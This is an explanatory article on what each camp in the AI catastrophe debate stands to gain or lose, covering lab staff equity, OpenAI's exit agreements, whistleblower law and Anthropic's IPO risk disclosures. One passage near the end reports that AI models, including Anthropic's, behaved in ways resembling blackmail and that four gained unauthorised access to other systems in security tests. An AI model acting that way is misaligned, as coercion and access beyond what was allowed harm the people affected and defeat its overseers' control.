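# What each side of the AI risk debate stands to gain or lose: money, reputation and ideology

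## The four camps and how a stake can bend a stated view

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Researchers' P(doom), an informal term for a person's stated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, ranges from well below 1 per cent to above 90 per cent. Much policy depends on which estimates are closer to the truth, since a government that believed the higher figures would have grounds to license, slow or stop the companies developing the technology.

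Most people who argue about AI risk stand to gain or lose from the answer, and they point this out about each other. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics called it advertising, or a bid for rules that would shut out smaller rivals. People who take the risk seriously reply that many of the loudest sceptics own shares in AI or chip companies. A stake is anything a speaker gains or loses depending on which view of AI risk prevails, or on which view the speaker voices. A speaker with a stake can still be sincere and right, but listeners have a reason to ask in which direction it might bias what the speaker says.

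### The camps

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Executives at all three have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and all three continue to build it. Their staff range from safety researchers who joined because they fear a catastrophe to engineers who think that fear is overblown. Executives elsewhere in the industry have been less worried. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical".

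Safety nonprofits study the risk, test models for dangerous abilities or campaign for limits on development. This camp includes METR, which evaluates models with the labs' cooperation, and PauseAI, which wants the labs to stop, though the two agree on little about tactics. It also includes funders, such as Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of the camp's people and much of its money come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

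Academic AI ethics critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now through discrimination, surveillance and badly paid data work. Some consider the catastrophe scenarios fantasy. Others accept that powerful AI could do enormous damage and think the danger comes from the companies that own it. "Academic" is a loose label, since Gebru runs an independent institute outside any university.

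Accelerationist investors hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Some in this camp completely dismiss the risk of catastrophe, and others concede a risk but think delay is worse. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia and has said he never worried about the technology, shares many of the camp's conclusions but not necessarily its philosophy.

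The camps overlap. A safety researcher at Anthropic works for one camp but often has friends in another and shares its convictions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds safety research and was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, while Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI.

### Money, reputation and ideology

A stake can be financial, reputational or ideological. A lab engineer who owns shares in the company has a financial stake, because rules that slowed the company down could make the shares worth less. A professor who has told journalists for years that language models are a dead end and a campaigner who has named a year for the catastrophe both have reputational stakes. Ideological stakes are harder to see. Someone who changed career because of effective altruist arguments about AI would have to rethink a good part of their life if the risk turned out to be negligible.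 An investor who regards regulation as the main obstacle to human progress would face a similar upheaval if AI turned out to need a lot of regulation.

### Four routes from stake to statement

A person's stake in AI can match their view of its risks even if the stake didn't cause the view. Selection can produce the match, because people who think AI will probably kill everyone seldom apply for jobs selling it, and safety nonprofits seldom hire people who think the danger is imaginary.

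Motivated reasoning means unknowingly weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one would like. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use a related process, "moral seduction", to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. In self-censorship, a person's belief stays the same, but they keep quiet about it because stating it would harm them.

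The remaining route is amplification, in which funders and media spread the views that suit them. This can work without changing what anyone thinks or says. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, compare industry sponsorship to a megaphone. Their example is Coca-Cola, whose funding of public health research shifted work on obesity from diet towards exercise. A sponsor can get that result by funding scientists who already study exercise.

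| Route | What changes | What an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who holds the job | The person said much the same before taking the job and says it after leaving |
| Motivated reasoning | The private view | Views drift once the stake arrives; anonymous answers match signed ones |
| Self-censorship | The public statement | Anonymous answers differ from signed ones; people speak up after they leave |
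| Amplification | Which speakers the public hears | Individuals stay put, but those with grants and airtime are a skewed sample of those with expertise |

A single case rarely shows how a person's stake and stated view are connected. An employee who sounds more pessimistic after leaving a lab may have been holding back while there, may have lost a motive to reason toward optimism, or may have left because they were becoming more pessimistic.

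### The direction of an incentive

Let *s* be the probability of catastrophe that a speaker states, and let *V(s)* be what the speaker gains by stating it. If *V* rises as *s* rises, the speaker has an incentive to state a higher risk, and if *V* falls, a lower one. The direction of the incentive doesn't indicate how strong it is or whether the speaker responds to it.

*V* is a sum of terms that can have opposite signs for the same person. Suppose a safety researcher holds a lot of equity in a frontier lab and is deciding whether to say 30 per cent in public instead of 5. The higher figure may annoy her employer and, if legislators listen, lower the value of her shares, so the money term falls. Her friends in the safety world and the nonprofits where she might work next will think better of her, so the standing term rises. If she wants stricter rules, the cause term rises too. An observer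 who knows only about her shares will miss the other two terms.

*V* can also rise over one range and fall over another. An executive may do best by sounding concerned but not alarmed, because some concern makes the product seem powerful and the company responsible, whereas a very high figure leads people to ask why the company is building it. The made-up curve *V(s)* = *s*(0.4 − *s*) has this shape, since its slope, 0.4 − 2*s*, is positive below 20 per cent and negative above. Under that incentive, an executive who privately believes 5 per cent will state a somewhat higher figure and one who believes 60 per cent will state a somewhat lower one, so their public figures will converge. Public agreement among people with the same job is therefore weak evidence that they privately agree.

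*V(s)* describes what someone gains or loses by saying something, which is different from what they gain or lose if it is true. Almost everyone has a reason to hope the real risk is low. A nonprofit director whose donors give more when they are frightened gains from stating a high risk, but would lose, along with everyone else, if the statement were correct. A lab shareholder who expects alarm to bring regulation benefits both from stating a low risk and from the risk being low. Wishful thinking comes from the stake in what is true, while salesmanship and self-censorship come from the stake in what is said.

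### What experiments show about private judgement

If stakes altered only speech, anonymous surveys would be enough to uncover what people think. Laboratory work suggests that the problem goes deeper.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their co-authors ran a series of bargaining experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the 1995 version. Two people play plaintiff and defendant, and both know they have read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before bargaining, each guesses what a judge awarded on the same evidence. A guess within $5,000 of the true figure, $30,560, earns a bonus, so a biased guess costs the guesser money. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses across the series still averaged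 almost twice those of defendants.

In the 1995 version, some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information and also report it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. If the result carries over to AI, it matters whether a person studied the arguments about catastrophe before or after joining a lab or a movement.

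Babcock and colleagues then tried to remove the bias, using 49 pairs of MBA students. In the untreated pairs, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When participants first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676 and the failure rate to 4 per cent. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

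Students might be easier to sway than professionals, but Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar exercise with 468 law students, note that earlier studies found self-serving judgements among lawyers too. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 working auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, and the investor's auditors 21 per cent. The difference is modest, but nobody's pay depended on the answer, and the auditors had just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

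Two further experiments in the same paper, each with 112 paid volunteers, tried to separate the effect of money from that of affiliation. A buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a company that a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned $3 if it fell within $3 million of the panel's. In the first of the two experiments, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned a share of the client's result and others could hope for more business, but the pay scheme made no significant difference. In the second, every agent earned a flat $9, and sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million on average and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. More than half of these agents bet that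 they were within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation, but only a quarter of them were.

Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to a partisan moved private beliefs more than money did. They suggest that people who are paid to take a side have an obvious external excuse for doing so, and therefore less need to persuade themselves. The finding about affiliation is solid enough to take seriously, but the finding about money is a much weaker guide to AI companies, because the sums were a few dollars and each combination of role and pay scheme had only about nine agents. Equity worth millions may affect beliefs differently. No panel of experts has the right answer on AI catastrophe either, which leaves more room for bias and no way to measure it in dollars.

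### Whether non-financial stakes are conflicts of interest

Medical researchers have argued for years over whether affiliation and belief belong in the same category as money. Bero and Grundy open with a 2005 Scottish case in which a judge ruled for Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the other side's unpaid experts, who had spent their careers on the research.

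They think treating beliefs as conflicts of interest is a harmful mistake. In their account, a conflict of interest is something a person could in principle give up, it biases judgement in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread far beyond one individual. Shares in a drug company meet all three conditions. Scientific training and personal beliefs do not, because nobody can divest from them. Nor does a desire for fame push consistently in one direction, since a scientist can find fame on either side of a controversy. Excluding people for their beliefs can also silence the wrong people. They cite an analysis of US drug advisory committees in which every exclusion for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

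Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial interests. To show how far non-financial interests can reach, they cite religious views about embryos, which held back stem cell research in several countries, arguably more extensively than any single industry could have. The two kinds also occur together, as when a drug company recruits a doctor as a "key opinion leader" and the doctor receives both a fee and recognition as an expert. In a published debate, Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues (2018), *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?*, the legal scholar Marc Rodwin took the opposite side, arguing that intellectual commitments show in what people publish, where ordinary scientific debate can correct for them,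 while financial interests often stay hidden.

Most publications on the subject favour the broader definition. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 96 per cent of 206 publications treated non-financial interests as conflicts. But 45 per cent of the publications were editorials, letters and other commentary, and only six discussed actual instances, so the figure measures opinion more than harm. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) go further in *Understanding “interests”* than in their earlier reply. They question whether there is any fixed ranking of interests for a secondary interest to violate.

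The test of consistent direction gives mixed results for AI. A researcher who wants fame can win it by predicting doom or by mocking such predictions. But anyone can say in advance which estimates will please safety campaigners and which will please accelerationists, so by this test belonging to a camp looks more like owning shares than Bero and Grundy's argument would suggest. Their point about removal holds up better, since a lab employee can sell shares but can't dispose of a conviction that way. Rodwin's point about visibility probably matters most to a listener, because ideological commitments in this dispute are mostly visible in essays, manifestos and old forum posts, while private shareholdings often are not.

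## Pay, shares and silence among lab employees

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the documents it had to file gave outsiders an unusually clear view of what a frontier lab's staff own.

### How lab staff earn their shares

Frontier labs typically pay technical staff a high salary and a grant of equity. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. The equity is often worth much more. Some of it is stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set at the time of the grant. Much of the rest is restricted stock units, which are promises of free shares at a later date. Both normally vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments, often over four years, and lose the unvested part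 if they leave early. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the first instalment there comes after six months.

When Anthropic went public, its staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to company filings cited in Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so the average option was worth about $80. With restricted stock units included, employees' equity was worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

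That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee owns. It ignores tax and the $5 billion or so that staff would have to pay to exercise their options, and it includes shares that haven't vested. Former employees probably hold part of the pool too. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. If that is right, a little over half the workforce has passed $10 million, and the median is probably much closer to that figure than to $44 million. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a special share class for employees other than the company's co-founders, but those shares carry only votes on a few matters and no right to money.

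### When they can sell

Most of this wealth is still on paper, because Anthropic's staff are under a lockup, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). The first-day allowance came to as many as 315 million shares (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*), though outsiders do not yet know how many the holders sold. The lockup lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for founders, with earlier release possible after certain quarterly results (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

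Many employees can't get most of their money out until spring 2027, and the share price has been volatile. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 two sessions later. By 30 November they were back at around $105 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

OpenAI is still private and has put off its own listing until 2027, the Miami Herald reports. Its staff therefore rely on tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy employees' shares at a fixed price. In a tender completed by August 2026, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion. This brought the total from three tenders to more than $15 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*, published on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic's staff also sold shares privately before the listing, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports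 that employees of the two companies had together cashed out $14 billion by June. A private company decides when to hold a tender and who may take part, which gives it leverage even over former employees.

Figures for the other labs are less complete. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. Fore reported in August that about 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes above $100 million after the listing, though most of them presumably earned that money building rockets and satellites. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, but that was an extreme case at a time of intense competition for researchers. Staff at Meta and Google DeepMind receive shares in parent companies that listed long ago, so they can generally sell as soon as the shares vest. Because those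 parents earn most of their money from advertising, a pause in frontier AI would probably reduce the value of a DeepMind researcher's shares by a smaller proportion than an Anthropic researcher's.

### What one warning costs

Consider an invented employee who holds $4 million in shares, half of them unvested. She is thinking of warning in public that her employer's next model could escape human control. Suppose the warning would raise the chance of a government-ordered pause by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, and that a pause would halve the value of her shares. Her expected loss through the market is

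0.00001 × $2,000,000 = $20.

Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that her employer dismisses her for it and she loses the $2 million in unvested shares. Her expected loss from that is

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

The employer's reaction costs her 5,000 times as much as the market's. Her warning would have to raise the chance of a pause by five percentage points for the two costs to be equal, and few employees have that much influence over a government. The employer's reaction would still cost her five times as much if the effect on the chance of a pause were a hundred times larger and the risk of dismissal ten times smaller. For comparison, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 per cent on their second day of trading, which would have taken $340,000 off a $4 million holding.

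At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a pause that halved its value would cost shareholders $750 billion. On the same assumption about the warning's effect, their combined expected loss is $7.5 million. The people who run the company for its shareholders therefore have a substantial reason to want the employee quiet, but her own shares give her little reason to stay quiet because almost none of that loss falls on her.

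The $20 doesn't include her financial stake in what is true. That stake is the whole $4 million, and it could make her slower to accept an argument for a pause in the first place.

The 5 per cent is the least well-supported number in the example, and the real figure must vary a lot with what the employee says. Chief executives of the labs talk about extinction themselves, so an employee who says AI might kill everyone may suffer no penalty. One who says her employer skipped a safety test takes a much bigger risk. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he has said that a memo he sent to its board about weak security was a major reason. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Employees who lose their jobs can also lose more than shares. A foreign researcher on an employer-sponsored US work visa generally has 60 days to find another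 sponsor or leave the country.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI threatened former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned. This became public through Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of human-level AI.

OpenAI told departing staff in an exit letter that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Those who refused risked losing money that most people would have considered theirs. The release had a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and it also barred them from revealing that the agreement existed.

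Kokotajlo refused. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and he expected to lose it.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel vested equity or keep its holders out of tender offers. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, a pledge that covered Kokotajlo's. It also released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

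In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures. The same month Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

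OpenAI apparently never carried out its threat, but the people who signed couldn't have known that it wouldn't. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders couldn't tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had serious complaints but had signed, so silence from ex-staff was poor evidence that they were content. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, since he expected to give up $1.7 million to stay free to speak, though he could still be wrong about AI.

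A stock market listing weakens this form of leverage over employees. Once an Anthropic employee's shares have vested and the lockup has ended, she can sell them through any broker, so the company can't stop her from selling by excluding her from a tender offer. The listing does not reduce the risk to her unvested shares.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to adopt any policy or contract that stops covered employees from reporting certain dangers, or to retaliate against those who report them. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the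 public from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

If an employee can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

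SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists or post their P(doom) on social media. An older California law stops employers from controlling their workers' political activities. It might protect someone who campaigns for AI regulation, but much less certainly than a statute written for that purpose would.

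Federal securities law helps in some cases. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation, and whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its staff if they report that it misled shareholders, for instance about its safety testing.

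If a law cut the hypothetical employee's chance of dismissal from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, her expected loss would fall to $20,000. That is a large improvement, but it is still a thousand times what she stands to lose through the market.

### Reasons to sound worried

Lab employees can also gain from taking the risk seriously, since some jobs exist only because of it. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent dangerous misuse of its models, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. If that analyst concluded that chatbots were no use to bomb-makers, she would be arguing that her own job was unnecessary.

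Safety teams also compete with product teams for staff and computing power, and they do better when their managers are worried. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It dissolved the team ten months later, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. But a safety team wouldn't gain by declaring the problem hopeless, because a lab has little use for researchers who can't help it. Safety teams benefit most if the danger is serious and more research will reduce it, so their incentive probably peaks somewhere in the middle of the scale, as it did for the executive in the earlier made-up curve.

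The effect of prestige is harder to determine. An employee who believes she is working on the most dangerous technology in history will see her job as grander than one who believes she is improving office software. But believing that AI is powerful is enough to produce that feeling, so an engineer who expects it to cure cancer can feel just as important.

Hiring may matter more than any of these, because it shapes the views of the whole staff. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* relays an unconfirmed account of a candidate whom Anthropic rejected after an interview that touched on open-source AI, reportedly with advice to "reflect" and get back in touch later. One anecdote can't establish a hiring policy, but if a company does select for concern about safety, colleagues will expect new hires to sound worried too and reward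 them for it.

These upward pressures are probably strong for safety staff and weak for most others. In August Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies, about 90 of them in sales. A salesperson or product engineer mainly has the employer's goodwill at stake, and keeping it usually means saying less about catastrophe, or at least nothing that embarrasses the company.

### The question about the stock going to zero

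Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and the company addresses this in a "culture interview" with every candidate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remember a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script. Two former employees said interviewers did not ask the question in the past, while posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, mention it in interviews in 2025.

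One person on Blind reported answering "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0" and thought the interviewer disliked it. Anyone who reads that post knows what to say instead, and Anthropic cannot check whether the answer is sincere. An offer is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in salary, plus the shares. Some candidates already spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, Fore reported, and a competent coach would prepare them for this question.

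Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making it falsely. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all candidates would accept losing their shares for the sake of safety, and that all of them say so. If 40 per cent of the others claim the same, then 71 per cent of the people who give the approved answer mean it. If candidates learn which answer is wanted and 90 per cent of the others give it, the figure falls to 53 per cent. The interviewer then learns almost nothing from the approved answer, and the question mainly screens out people who are frank about money.

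It may still do some good. A candidate who finds it absurd might withdraw, and an employee who has said aloud that safety comes first may find it awkward to argue the opposite later. Amodei also encourages such declarations after recruits choose Anthropic. Fore reported in December that when recruits cite some responsible practice as their reason, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that he says this has often led rivals to look more closely at Anthropic's policies. But such a recruit is giving a reason that pleases her new employer, and she has just accepted shares that may make her rich, so her explanation is weak evidence of why she took the job.

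Giving shares away would be more convincing than any answer in an interview. According to Canelakes, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the equity they pledge to donate.

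## Whether warning of catastrophe pays for AI companies and their executives

An employee's warning hardly moves her company's share price, but a chief executive's might. For a chief executive with a $20 billion holding, a 1 per cent change in the price is worth $200 million. Suppose his warning raised the chance of a government-ordered pause by one percentage point, and a pause would halve the price. His expected loss would be 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, or five million times the $20 that the employee in the earlier example stood to lose through the market. If the same warning persuaded investors that the technology was more powerful than they had thought, he could gain a similar amount. For someone that rich, control of the company or a place in history may matter more than the money.

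### The claim that doom is marketing

Some critics say that AI executives talk about extinction because it helps sell their products. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do by taking its makers' boasts as fact. Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in 2023 that AI start-ups wanted the public to be afraid of their products. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that being loud about safety risks is good PR for Anthropic because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, as in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

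The argument is strongest when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A start-up can't prove that its product will transform the economy, but if its founder says the product might end civilisation, listeners are likely to conclude that it is at least powerful. Investors may think of the profits, and ambitious engineers may want to work on it. The warning also makes the firm look more responsible than firms that don't give one. Even if the founder is sincere, investors and journalists choose which founders get money and airtime, and they may favour those with the most dramatic story.

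Some cases fit the claim that warning of danger benefits AI companies. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. The model wrote passable paragraphs, and the decision to withhold it made news around the world. In 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because the model had found severe security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *AI, at a Crossroads*, a Substack essay, notes that some observers thought the announcement was overhyped.

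Both announcements were about what a particular model could do, and a model that finds flaws in every browser is useful to some people. A warning that future models might escape their makers' control is a worse advertisement, because it implies that the product may not do what the customer wants.

### The claim that warnings cost money

The opposing claim is that warnings hurt AI companies by giving legislators a reason to regulate, making customers and insurers nervous, and annoying governments that want AI built quickly. Its best evidence is that executives who had the most to gain from the AI boom didn't issue such warnings. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang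 were equally dismissive. According to *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz's history of the field, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 partly to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

A defender of the marketing claim can answer that Microsoft and Amazon did not need the pitch because they already had customers and cash, whereas a young lab has to explain why it needs billions of dollars for a product that barely exists. That is a fair reply, but it limits the claim to new firms that sell little besides AI, and it implies that their warnings should fade as they grow rich.

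### Recruits, customers, insurers and governments

Warnings probably help most with recruitment. OpenAI's original non-profit structure attracted people who worried about who would control the technology, and Anthropic later attracted many people with the same worry. This advantage has presumably shrunk at Anthropic, because the average employee's equity was worth tens of millions of dollars at the listing and people will now apply for the money alone.

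Warning of catastrophe can help or hurt a company's business with customers. Ortutay reports that Anthropic courts businesses by stressing how seriously it takes safety. But a bank choosing a model mainly wants one that won't leak its data or delete its files, and a forecast of human extinction is at best indirect evidence of that. A company with a reputation for safety also has more to lose from a safety incident than one that had never mentioned safety. Anthropic told investors that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could do significant damage to its business.

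Dealing with insurers gives AI companies an incentive to play down the risk of catastrophe, if it gives them any incentive at all. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover the harm. A company that keeps issuing such warnings is unlikely to get cheap cover. But insurers have their own analysts and would worry about a catastrophe whether or not the company mentioned it.

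Governments have imposed the most visible penalties. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. As Nolan recounts, President Trump announced in February 2026 that he had ordered the whole federal government to drop Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other harms the company thinks its public positions could bring, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff.

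The Pentagon dispute is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's offence was restricting how a customer could use its product. It might have made the same refusal without mentioning extinction, or signed the contract despite all its warnings. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) in June, blamed fear more directly, saying that anyone who invests trillions in something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest.

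That interest can also help the company. Lansing notes that in September Amodei attended Trump's summit for AI executives and had a private dinner with Trump beforehand, at which they reportedly discussed regulation. Few chief executives of five-year-old companies get that kind of access. Critics raise the separate question of whether it leads to rules that favour the firm, which they call regulatory capture. Whether the interest helps or hurts the company could also change with the party in power, since Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

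### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was the closest thing until then to a test of how investors respond to talk of catastrophe. That June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* had suggested that a premium valuation would mean the market preferred safety to speed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might instead discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

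A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus that lists "risk factors" that could hurt investors. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28 per cent. Ortutay compares this with SpaceX, which had listed in June and used 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15 per cent. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in the one Facebook, now Meta, published before its listing.

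Most of those pages cover ordinary matters such as computing costs, competitors and the loss of key staff, so the length has little to do with extinction. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't seen as an extinction risk, used 50,400 words in the same comparison.

Anthropic's SEC filing covers extinction in one long sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full. Anthropic writes there that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and operators lack appropriate safeguards. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns that autonomous systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. It also reports that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of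 its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

Mills calls this an unusually candid warning and says no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes in an offering. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes extinction seriously, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down the danger in the same document. He objects that the company mentions extinction briefly, in the passive voice, and treats controlling AI as a mostly prosaic problem. He thinks it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives little space to the risks to anyone other than investors.

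Mowshowitz's reading fits the contrast between the prospectus and what Amodei says elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put his P(doom) between 10 and 25 per cent, whereas the sentence in the prospectus gives no probability, attributes the concern to unnamed people and makes the danger conditional on missing safeguards. In the video that Anthropic made for prospective investors, Amodei said the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully, but the line quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) is about creating "an age of miracles". If fear of extinction were a good way to sell shares, Anthropic would have had reason to use it in that video. The company seems to have judged that investors would rather hear about the technology's benefits.

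### Why the prospectus mentions extinction at all

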